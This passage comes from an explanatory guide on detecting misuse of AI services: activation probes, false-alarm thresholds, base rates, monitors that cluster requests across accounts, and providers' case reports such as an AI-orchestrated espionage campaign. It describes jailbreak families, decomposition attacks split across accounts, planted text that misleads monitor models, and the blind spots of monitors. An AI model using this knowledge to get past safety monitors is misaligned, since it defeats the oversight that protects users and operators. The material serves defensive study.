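Google DeepMind and Anthropic measured different things, so these results, which look much worse than Anthropic's, are not directly comparable. To succeed against Anthropic's system, which also checked the model's responses, testers had to get detailed answers to most of a set of questions about weapons. Google DeepMind counted each missed prompt as a failure, even if the attacker could not have used it to get further. Its probes also used one layer of the model, while Anthropic's used all of them, a design that Kramár and colleagues did not test. Google has since deployed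 probes of this kind in public versions of Gemini.

### Reflection AI's cyber probe

An AI agent may work for hours on a task that is only partly harmful. Identifying the harmful part allows the service to stop that step and let the rest continue. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe they built for this purpose at Reflection AI, a company that develops its own language models. They divided about 52,000 conversations into more than a million chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. An AI judge labelled every chunk by answering a series of questions about the company's cyber policy.

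The probe has about 350,000 parameters and a small memory, which it updates at every token. Its score can therefore depend on earlier parts of the conversation, and the chosen version needs no smoothing. The memory starts empty in each new conversation, so it does not help detect an attack split over several accounts.

The researchers set each detector's thresholds so that it flagged at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a calibration set. On new conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a large language model prompted to act as a text monitor, detected 72.7%. In one test conversation, a user asked an agent to permanently destroy a company's billing records and described this as routine cleanup. The probe flagged both the request and the agent's first steps towards carrying it out, but Kimi K3 flagged neither.

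That comparison favours the probe in two ways. The probe flagged more harmless chunks than Kimi K3 did, 10.8% against 7.2%, although the researchers checked some of these and thought many were harmful. It had also learned from the same AI judge that supplied the test's correct answers, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy. The two were almost equal at detecting whether a conversation contained any harm, at 94.1% and 92.6%. On a separate set of single requests, Kimi K3 and two other text monitors did better than the probe at low false-positive rates. The probe's advantage is in finding where harm occurs in a long conversation, using a small fraction of the computation.

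In 28% of the harmful test conversations, the detector raised its first flag only after the first harmful chunk had ended, and in another 6% it raised none.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that an automated attacker had used successfully against their model. The attacker had succeeded in 8.27% of all attempts without the probe, whereas 0.56% would have succeeded without being flagged by the end of the response if the probe had been in place. For 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour the attacker had pursued, at least one successful attack still went unflagged. The attacker had never faced the probe, so the replay does not measure how well the probe would detect attacks designed to evade it.

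The team measured the probe's effect on speed with 64 people using the model at once on four graphics processors. When the probe shared one of the processors, the service produced 4.8% less text per second, and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor cut the loss in output to 0.6%, but the company then pays for five processors instead of four, so average output per processor falls by about 20%.

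### Fitting a probe into a live service

A model service handles many customers' requests in one batch, and the batch changes at every step. Software that runs a probe must match each activation to its request, or it may stop the wrong person's answer. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a free library that does this for vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. The operator supplies the probe.

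Undercurrent can run a probe inline or asynchronously. An inline probe runs as part of generating the response and can stop it. An asynchronous probe works from a separate queue, so it does not delay the customer, but it can only report what it finds. If it falls behind, the operator has to choose between losing data and slowing the model down. When Khatri tested this with a deliberately slow probe, it either skipped about half of the activations or cut the speed of the service by more than half.

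The operator also has to decide what happens when an inline probe takes too long. The service can continue without a verdict, which Khatri recommends for monitoring quality, or it can stop the response, which is better for a safety check. On vLLM, waiting for one probe delays every request in the batch, and a response continues for at least one more token after the service tries to stop it.

Khatri measured Undercurrent's effect on speed only with GPT-2, a small 2019 model, on a laptop without a graphics processor. The slowdown was too small to distinguish from random variation, but a probe would take a larger share of the running time on faster hardware, so Reflection AI's measurements are a better guide for a large service. Khatri advises against relying on a probe as the only safety control, because it may fail on data unlike its training examples and nobody knows how well it would resist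 a determined attacker.

A detector cannot recognise a bypass attempt in traffic it does not receive. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap at Anthropic, which built the Constitutional Classifiers. The company first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025 but did not run the classifiers on its contractors' chats until April 2026.

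## Alert thresholds and false alarms

A detector produces scores, so the operator has to choose a threshold above which the system acts. Usually, the operator decides what share of harmless cases it is willing to flag, scores a sample of them, and sets the threshold so that only that share scores higher. If the retailer can tolerate a 1% false-positive rate, it might score 10,000 harmless messages and set the threshold at the 101st highest score, which leaves 100 messages, or 1%, above it.

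Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the rule like this:

τ = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x ∈ C})

Here C is the sample of harmless cases, s(x) is the detector's score for case x, and α is the permitted share of false alarms. Q₁₋α is the quantile that leaves a share α of the scores above it. The system flags any new case that scores above the threshold τ. The calculation doesn't use any attacks, so the operator has to measure separately how many the threshold catches.

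For Google DeepMind's probes, Kramár and colleagues instead chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error. This measure gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic and the least to false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The weights make the trade-off explicit, but someone still has to choose them.

### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

A threshold from a small sample may be wrong by chance. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* gives the smallest number of harmless cases, m, that lets an operator be confident that the true false-positive rate is no higher than α:

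m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

Here δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. For a 5% limit and 95% confidence, m is 59. If more than 5% of harmless cases scored above some level, the chance that 59 independent cases would all fall below it would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, about 4.8%. By the same formula, a 1% limit needs 299 cases and a 0.05% limit needs 5,990.

With the minimum number of cases, the threshold must be the highest score in the sample, which may be too high to catch many attacks. A larger sample allows a lower threshold with the same confidence. In one of the paper's tests, 372 cases allowed a threshold at the twelfth-highest score for a 5% limit.

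The cases must also be independent, so 59 messages from one customer about one parcel would not be enough. Another test, of an AI agent using business software in a browser, had only 23 independent harmless tasks. That was too few even for a 10% limit, which needs 29, so the paper set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms. Reporting this as a false-positive rate of zero would have been misleading.

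### Why most flags are false when attacks are rare

Suppose that 100 of the retailer's million daily exchanges are bypass attempts. If π is the share of exchanges that are attempts, T the true-positive rate and F the false-positive rate, then:

precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

The table applies this to four detectors.

| False-positive rate | True-positive rate | Attempts flagged per day | Harmless exchanges flagged per day | Precision |
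|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41.6% | 42 | 9,999 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 80% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 100% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 0.05% | 90% | 90 | 500 | 15% |

The second row uses the error rates of the detector that had 80% precision on the retailer's 1,050 test messages. The third row shows that even perfect detection barely helps if the false-positive rate stays at 1%. For half the flags to be real with 90% detection, the retailer would need a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, or one false flag per 11,000 harmless exchanges.

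In a 2000 paper on network security, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers write a million log records a day, with two intrusions affecting ten records each. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false-alarm rate, 58% of alarms would still be real if the detector caught only 70% of intrusions, so the false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate. Axelsson believed that staff would soon learn to ignore a system whose alarms were mostly false, but relied on studies of industrial plant operators because nobody had tested this in computer security.

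The 0.05% in the last row is the share of live traffic that Anthropic's production system flagged, as Cunningham and colleagues reported. That share includes any real attacks, so the false-positive rate may be somewhat lower. The 90% and the 100 daily attempts are assumptions. With 1,000 attempts a day, precision in the last row would rise to 64%. The retailer cannot know the true number of attempts, because it sees only those it detects or hears about.

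### When real traffic differs from the sample

The threshold formula's guarantee holds only if new traffic resembles the sample. Tehabsim and colleagues tested what happens when it does not, using four detectors that read a model's internal state. They ran the detectors on four older open models with seven or eight billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) and attacked the models with twelve families of jailbreak. One detector was a linear probe. Another, MTK, compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of 1,600 stored examples, half harmless and half malicious.

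The researchers first set each threshold for a 5% false-positive rate, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. MTK's false-positive rate stayed close to 5% on other Dolly prompts. On harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which real users had written, it flagged between 11.6% (on Llama-3) and 27.2% (on Mistral). At the retailer's volume, that would mean 116,000 to 272,000 false flags a day instead of the planned 50,000.

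The gap arises because Dolly prompts get lower scores than the prompts real users write, not because the sample was small. Chance could plausibly have raised the rate only to about 9%, and a threshold from an equally small sample of ToxicChat prompts produced fewer false alarms. The other detectors had similar problems. On a second collection of real-user prompts, the false-alarm rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model, counting a simple text-based detector included for comparison.

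Setting MTK's threshold on ToxicChat instead cut its false-positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but also lowered detection. On Llama-2, the average detection rate across the twelve attack families fell from 96.5% to 57%. The threshold that achieved 96.5% had flagged nearly a quarter of real users' harmless prompts.

Other detectors show the same kind of drift:

- One version of *SALLIE* (2026), a detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections in text and images, had a threshold meant to flag at most 0.1% of harmless examples. It flagged 6% of the harmless text in its final test.
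- In a test of prompt injection against an AI agent, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* set thresholds for a 10% limit. They flagged between 18.7% and 20% of the harmless cases.
- Google DeepMind's probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens, which flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, flagged only 1.1% of ordinary short ones at the same threshold.

The refusal rate measured on public chats can also be higher than the rate in real use. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats, and both refused a smaller share of Anthropic's own traffic. Fewer refusals are good for users, but Anthropic could have lowered the thresholds, and perhaps caught more attacks, without exceeding its limit.

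### What a high AUROC can hide

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses at random has 0.5. Because AUROC doesn't depend on any threshold, it is convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how one will perform in use.

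Suppose a detector scores 1,000 harmless prompts and 100 attacks, and every attack scores below the top 80 harmless prompts but above the other 920. Each attack outranks 92% of the harmless prompts, so the AUROC is 0.92. But a 5% limit on the false positive rate allows only 50 harmless prompts above the threshold, so the threshold must be higher than every attack's score, and the detector catches no attacks.

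Tehabsim and colleagues found something very close to this in their tests. The table shows MTK's results on two of the models, with thresholds set for 5% on real-user prompts.

| Attack family | Llama-3: AUROC | Llama-3: detected | Mistral: AUROC | Mistral: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA: a fixed template plus a string of text that helps the attack work | 0.918 | 0.2% | 0.981 | 100% |
| Zulu: the request translated into Zulu | 0.975 | 75.2% | 0.958 | 68.8% |
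| AutoDAN: templates that software improves step by step | 0.984 | 95.6% | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| DrAttack: the request split into parts | 0.960 | 86.2% | 0.928 | 12.4% |
| Average of all twelve families | 0.962 | 74.2% | 0.943 | 60.8% |

On Llama-2, MTK detected 11.4% of SAA prompts when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all SAA prompts when it flagged 7.6% of harmless ones. Its 100% detection rate on Mistral was partly luck, since the median was about 30% over 50 runs with different random choices, including which examples MTK stored.

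With a stricter limit of 1%, the highest average detection rate among the four internal detectors on any model was 41.6%, which the linear probe achieved on Llama-3 with an average AUROC of 0.938. MTK had a higher AUROC on the same model, 0.962, but detected only 17.4%, so anyone choosing between the two by AUROC would have picked the one that caught fewer attacks at this limit. The simple text-based detector, which looks for improbable strings of words, ranked attacks little better than chance overall, but on three of the four models it caught every SAA prompt, even at the 1% limit. It could be a useful addition to a detector that misses those prompts.

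*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* found a similar gap in its prompt-injection test. At a threshold set for a 5% limit, a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out an attacker's instructions.

The 41.6% figure is weak evidence about the detectors that large providers now use, because the four models are small and old and the linear probe learned from only 1,600 prompts. The researchers also had to adapt some detectors that were designed for other models. The results at a 1% false-alarm rate are imprecise, since that rate allows only five false alarms among the 500 harmless test prompts. The best probe flagged just two of these prompts, so a slightly lower threshold might have detected more attacks.

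Tehabsim and colleagues also counted attack prompts, whether or not they would have worked. When they checked 40 responses that an automated judge had labelled harmful, only three contained help that someone could act on. On the other hand, all the attacks had already been published and nobody had adjusted them to evade the detectors, so a determined attacker would probably evade detection more often.

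### False alarms in long sessions

A detector that checks every message or every step of an agent's work has many chances to raise a false alarm in one session. If each check has a false-positive rate p and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each check has a 5% false alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a session is 22.6% after 5 checks, 40.1% after 10 and 64.2% after 20. Real checks are rarely independent. A customer who works in computer security may set off the detector repeatedly while most other customers never do, and then fewer sessions contain a false alarm than the independent case predicts. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* points out that operators therefore cannot use the per-check rate alone to predict how many sessions they will interrupt. With a per-check rate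 of p and n checks per session, the share of sessions with a false alarm can be anywhere from p to n times p, up to a maximum of 100%.

Alfano and colleagues found that Reflection AI's cyber probe flagged 0.8% of the chunks in harmless conversations but 5.44% of the conversations themselves. They had based their 5% limit on whole conversations rather than chunks because one false flag can interrupt an otherwise harmless session.

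An operator can do the same by taking the highest score in each harmless session and applying the quantile formula to those maximums. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this with a small correction for sample size. With 200 harmless sessions and a 5% limit, the correction allows nine to exceed the threshold instead of ten. False alarms stayed within the chosen limits in tests on harmful conversations. Detection rates depended on the classifier that supplied the scores. They stayed below 80% with a general-purpose safety classifier but came close to 100% on a different dataset with a classifier trained for that task.

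Limiting false alarms across a whole session requires a stricter threshold for each check. If each session has 20 independent checks, keeping false alarms to 1% of sessions requires a false-positive rate of about 0.05% per check. Raising the threshold to reach that rate means more attacks will score below it and go undetected.

Alfano and colleagues also ran their probe on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the longest of which had about a million tokens. At the 5% setting, it flagged 0.56% of them, or about 18. In sessions of more than 128,000 tokens, it flagged a smaller share than two other probe designs. However, 18 flagged sessions across six length bands are too few to show precisely how false alarms increase with length. Three language models used as text monitors flagged at most 0.09% of the sessions, but they classified each session as a whole and so had fewer chances to raise a false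 alarm.

Every method the researchers compared also became less accurate further into a conversation. Long conversations differ in content as well as length, so length may not be the only cause. Whatever the cause, the detector is least reliable in long sessions, which also have the most opportunities for false alarms.

### Setting and rechecking a threshold in practice

The retailer should set its threshold using its own customers' messages rather than a public collection, because the share of messages flagged can vary widely with their source. At the same thresholds, the cyber probe flagged 0.56% of the coding sessions, 2.5% of harmless synthetic conversations and 6.9% of harmless conversations from real deployments. The retailer's sample should include long complaints, messages in other languages and messages from the Christmas rush, which a single quiet week might leave out.

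Real traffic also contains some attacks. If 100 in a million exchanges are attacks, a random sample of 10,000 would include about one. With a 1% false-alarm limit, one attack among the 100 highest scores barely changes the threshold. With a 0.05% limit, only five exchanges may score above the threshold, so a single attack among them could raise it noticeably. Staff can avoid this by reading the few dozen highest-scoring exchanges and removing any attacks before they calculate the threshold.

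Once the detector is running, the retailer can use the share of traffic it flags as a rough measure of the false-positive rate, because nearly all flags are false. If that share doubles after the retailer adds a returns service to the assistant, staff can read a random sample of 50 new flags. If almost all are harmless, the threshold no longer suits the traffic. If many are real attempts, someone may be running a campaign against the retailer.

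The number of flags doesn't show how many attacks the detector misses. To estimate that, the retailer needs a collection of known attacks, and it should report the detection rate for each family separately. MTK's average detection rate on Llama-3 was 74.2%, but it missed almost all SAA prompts, and an attacker needs only one family that works. Each family also needs enough examples for a precise estimate. In the prompt-injection test, a probe detected 20 of 38 attacks at one setting, which is consistent with a true rate from 36% to 69%.

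A change meant to improve detection of one attack family can weaken detection of others. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious examples with ones resembling SAA prompts, detection of SAA on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%, and SAA detection fell too. The retailer should therefore retest every family after any such change.

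It should do the same whenever the provider updates the model or the retailer changes the assistant's instructions or tools. An update can affect text classifiers as well as probes, because it may change the style of the responses the classifiers score. The old threshold may then no longer give the same false-positive rate. A business with a million exchanges a day can collect a new sample quickly. Most of the work is checking that the highest-scoring messages are harmless.

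## Detecting misuse spread over many sessions and accounts

A detector that scores one conversation at a time can find only the harm in that conversation. Suppose forty customer accounts each ask the retailer's assistant once for the delivery address on the same stranger's order. Each request alone could be a mistyped order number, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares the forty records.

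Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a much larger case. An app studio based in China ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, although Claude wrote the messages for about three in four profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these fake profiles talking to at least 25,000 real people. The studio's instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange showed the deception or the charges to users. A classifier that checked each of the 2.36 million messages separately could have detected little wrong with most of them.

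### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the major steps.

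Each task that reached the model looked legitimate on its own. The attackers therefore went unnoticed for long enough to launch their campaign, and their sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second, which is faster than any person could type. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attackers were identified by joining evidence from separate agent sessions.

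Investigators then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. They banned accounts as they found them, warned affected organisations where appropriate and coordinated with the authorities. Afterwards, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to detect such campaigns earlier.

High request volume is a convenient sign of misuse, but a slower operation would not produce it. A monitor that could identify related requests by their content would not have to depend on volume.

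### A monitor that compares conversations

Brown and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon University, built a monitor of this kind. It looks for related requests from different accounts while the requests are still arriving, so that it can refuse one before the model answers. For each new request, it works like this:

1. An ordinary single-conversation monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
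2. Another model converts the same text into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The system compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster, a group of earlier requests with similar embeddings. The request joins the closest cluster and shifts its centre slightly. If even the closest one is too different, the request starts a new cluster.
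4. The system stores the request and its score in the cluster, leaving out duplicates.
5. If the evidence in the cluster passes a threshold, a language model reads the new request beside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to allow it.

The language model also reads any request whose own score is high but not quite high enough for an outright refusal.

In the third step, the system measures similarity by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results:

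similarity = e₁c₁ + e₂c₂ + … + eₙcₙ

Here e₁ to eₙ are the numbers in the request's embedding and c₁ to cₙ are those for the cluster's centre. A higher total means a closer match.

To meet the threshold in the last step, the highest few scores in the cluster must add up to more than a set level. Enough of the earlier requests must also be at least moderately suspicious, so that one high score cannot trigger a review by itself. Suppose the system adds the top four scores, requires a total above 2.0 and ignores anything below 0.4. Four requests from four accounts score 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6. A single-conversation monitor with a threshold of 0.8 would flag none of them, but their total is 2.1, so the language model reviews them together.

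Clusters also reduce the amount of computation. If a service had stored a million conversations in 5,000 clusters, it would compare each new request with 5,000 cluster centres instead of every conversation. Only the few requests that reach the last step need a language model to read several conversations at once.

### Results on simulated traffic

To test the monitor, the researchers built an attack that spread one hacking task over several accounts, then mixed its conversations into a stream of harmless ones, mostly records of AI agents writing software or using websites. A monitor that examined one conversation at a time caught nearly every attack contained in a single conversation, but it caught the spread-out attack only about a fifth as often. By the time it did, the attacker had typically taken at least twice as many actions.

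The next table compares that monitor with the one that uses clusters. Both use GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model. A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses at least one of its requests.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single-conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With clusters | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
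| 100 | Single-conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With clusters | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Single-conversation, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | With clusters, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The clusters also reduced the detection delay by about 30%. With 100 harmless conversations for each attack conversation, the delay on the paper's main measure fell from 37.2 attacker steps to 25.4. About 99% of requests had negligible added waiting time because the system only had to score them and find their cluster. The rest had to wait for the language model's review.

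Brown and colleagues report that the advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. The retailer's assumed rate of 100 attempts per million exchanges means about 10,000 harmless exchanges for each attempt, a hundred times the highest ratio in the tests. Even in one simulated stream with 272 attack conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, a provider would refuse about 1,170 harmless conversations at the 4.3% rate. A provider could hardly refuse that many, but it might use the same flags to decide which accounts to investigate first. A stronger language model would probably make fewer mistakes, but it might also improve the single-conversation monitor, and the tests don't show how much of the gap would remain.

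Six testers then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked, making more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. Related requests were sometimes placed in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and ambiguous old requests stayed in a cluster's memory and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the monitor to check several nearby clusters and to show the language model only the most suspicious entries. The monitor caught 528 of the 644 sessions in which some testers tried to mislead that language model with planted text.

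The researchers were surprised to find that the monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks. People trying to break a model's guardrails reuse variants of the same prompt, even after changing user IDs, so the monitor flagged their attempts more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions. For most services this may be the more useful ability, since repeated jailbreak attempts require far less organisation than an espionage campaign.

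The monitor's designers acknowledge that it does not solve the problem. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the general limit in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. If a service cannot link identities and retries are free, grouping requests cannot provide strong protection without many false blocks. They suggest changing those conditions, for example by linking accounts more reliably or making new identities cost something.

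The retailer is better placed to do this than its provider. It could limit order questions to customers who have bought something and link accounts that share a payment card or delivery address. A daily count of refused order lookups across all accounts would show the jump caused by the forty address requests, so the retailer doesn't need embeddings to find them. But families also share cards and addresses, so a link between two accounts is a reason to review them but not enough to block them.

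### Flags that come too early

Even when all the evidence is in one conversation, a monitor may flag it at the wrong moment. In October 2026, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi tested this with 17 monitor configurations and about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work (*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*). In some transcripts, a user splits a harmful task into requests that look innocent on their own, and in others the agent encounters a prompt injection. Each transcript is a single conversation, so the benchmark does not test monitoring across accounts.

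The researchers marked a "harm window" in each harmful transcript. The window opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when the agent carries out the attacker's overall goal. In one transcript, the agent decides at message 25 to send a phishing email, and at message 68 it sends the stolen passwords to the attacker. A flag at message 1 would come before there was any evidence, and one at message 71 would be too late to prevent the theft.

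These are the results for four of the configurations on the divided tasks, with Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor, allowed to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUROC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message only | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation, judging what the requests add up to | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
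| The whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Passages that another model has extracted from the conversation | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

The monitor with the highest AUROC in the table was also the worst at timing. Almost all the mistimed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early flag has some value because the monitor picked out a conversation that turned out to be harmful, but someone reviewing the case then will find little evidence and may dismiss the alert. The timing results also depend on exactly where the window starts, since accepting flags up to four messages earlier raised the share of well-timed flags by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors the researchers checked.

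Judging the agent's actions also worked better on prompt injections. The monitor that judged the agent's latest action had an AUROC of 0.985, while the one that judged what the requests added up to had an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. But monitors that judged actions also raised alarms when no harm had occurred. When the agent refused the harmful request as soon as it came up, most of the models tested as monitors still flagged between 28% and 48% of the transcripts.

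The timing figures are approximate. One model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated their tools, and another marked where the harm in the divided tasks began. When a different model marked 40 of the transcripts again, it chose exactly the same message in only 67.5% of them. Pramod and colleagues also chose the best threshold after seeing the test results, and fixing it beforehand lowered Gemma's share of well-timed flags by about 12 percentage points on average.

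The benchmark's scoring is a reason for caution about the 30% improvement in the cluster tests. Brown and colleagues counted any refused attacker request as a detection, so their figures do not show whether the monitor had good evidence at the time of the refusal or guessed correctly from a suspicious beginning.

### How investigators link accounts

A cluster of similar requests justifies investigation but doesn't prove misuse, because thirty students with the same computer security homework would produce one too. The large providers therefore employ threat-intelligence teams to investigate suspicious activity and try to find out who is behind it. Anthropic says its team names those responsible only where the evidence allows.

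Investigators often link accounts through what the operators did outside the AI service. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) connects a group of ChatGPT accounts with known hacking groups, in at least one case because someone had reportedly sent phishing messages from the account's registration email address. Anthropic traced about 70 apparently independent news websites to one Claude account because they shared a hosting setup. The sites had also published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other.

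OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) shows how investigators weigh such links. OpenAI had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that wrote posts criticising American technology policy. A network of accounts on X was also falsely claiming that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. The X accounts did not seem to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company's own logs could not have connected them to the first group. However, they had reposted material from that group, and accounts from both had quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. OpenAI concluded that the two were probably one network. One account had also shared images used by an older operation, but OpenAI considered this too little evidence to link the two operations conclusively.

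An account does not always correspond to one person. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, an account that had written a grant application for poxvirus research turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Investigators would have misread nearly all of its tens of thousands of messages if they had attributed them to one user. In another case, one person in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to produce fake political news. Anthropic now looks for the operation's habits, including the fixed format of its output, because it expects the operator to return under new names.

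### Bans and shared findings

Banning accounts stops an operation only until its operators get new ones. Anthropic says operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of Anthropic's models, and quickly switched to a second set when it banned the first. In another case, a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude returned within days of being banned. Anthropic therefore tries to attribute accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together. It can also require suspicious users to verify their identity, which is one way to provide the reliable links that Sun and colleagues consider necessary. This means some legitimate users must hand over identity documents or lose access.

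A provider also sees only the part of an operation that uses its own models. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, another company's model to give its human workers suggested replies, and a third model to make profile pictures. Each provider would have seen an ordinary use of its product. Anthropic passed its findings to the other AI companies involved and told Apple and Google how the apps had got through their store reviews. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that this kind of activity is seldom limited to one platform, and that some operators use different AI models for different stages of their work.

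Providers also receive information from other companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI banned a network of accounts, probably based in Cambodia, whose operators ran romance, investment and gambling scams and posed as police to demand fines. It then gave other companies and the authorities further signs for recognising the group. Another company can search its own records for a shared sign, such as a web domain or an email address, without seeing anybody's conversations.

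### The 832 banned accounts

Individual cases give little idea of what attackers usually do. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The company's analysts compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave it a risk score. They found that 560 accounts (67.3%) had used AI to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware, while only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move through a network after breaking in.

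Counting an attacker's techniques, as security teams have often done, no longer works well as a measure of how dangerous the attacker is, because AI can supply the techniques. The least skilled people in the study used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. The espionage group of 2025 used 30, comparable to many accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk, yet its risk score was 100, the maximum. The group stood out because it had built software around the model that carried the attack from one stage to the next with little human help. Counting techniques won't reveal this, but investigators have a better chance of seeing it if they follow how the requests connect.

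The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Anthropic considers this consistent with AI making attackers more dangerous. But the 832 accounts include only those that Anthropic caught and banned, and for which it had enough detail. If its detectors had become better at finding advanced attackers during the year, the share would have risen even if the attackers had not changed.

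The same caution applies to all the providers' reports, because they leave out misuse that nobody noticed. Anthropic describes the cases in its September 2026 report as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical misuse. None of the cyber operations in the report used the company's Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. The safeguards may have kept attackers away, but the report would look the same if some had used those models without being caught. The report also includes a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic that Anthropic first identified through a tip from outside researchers. As with the scam network that WhatsApp reported to OpenAI, the provider did not discover the operation unaided.

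Google says it uses classifiers and protections inside Gemini and disables malicious accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also draws on the work of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which investigates break-ins at other organisations. These investigations can reveal attacks that no AI provider had flagged, but only where the victim has noticed something wrong and asked for help.

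## Detecting anomalous logins, keys and usage

A thief with a working password or key can ask ordinary questions, so the retailer has to compare an account's current use with its owner's past use. Most of these comparisons are simple arithmetic on fields already in the log, such as the time, network address, client program and number of tokens.

### Signals from logins

Software can detect password guessing by counting the failed logins on each account over a short period and flagging the account when the count passes a limit, such as ten failures in ten minutes. An attacker can stay below that limit by trying one common password on each of 300 accounts, so the software should also count the accounts with failed logins from each network address. A successful login straight after a run of failures is more worrying than the failures alone, because the last guess may have been right. These checks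 don't detect the use of a stolen session token or API key, because the thief never uses the login page.

The software can also check whether the account has used this device or client program before. A client program identifies itself in a short text called a user agent, but any program can send any text, so a familiar user agent proves little. One way to measure how unusual a value is:

surprise = −log₂(share of the account's past logins with that value)

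A browser that appears in half of a customer's past logins scores 1, and one that appears in 1 of 1,024 scores 10. A value that has never appeared would have an infinite score, so the software assigns it a small share instead of zero. The same formula works for countries and authentication methods, and the software adds the scores to get a total for the login. But the total can be too high when one event changes several values. For example, a customer who buys a new phone has a new device, a new client program and perhaps a new login method, so the software can count that purchase three times.

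For network addresses, the software consults lists of known risks, such as addresses that have taken part in attacks. It can also look up roughly where each address is and work out how fast the user would have had to travel:

speed = distance between the two places / time between the two logins

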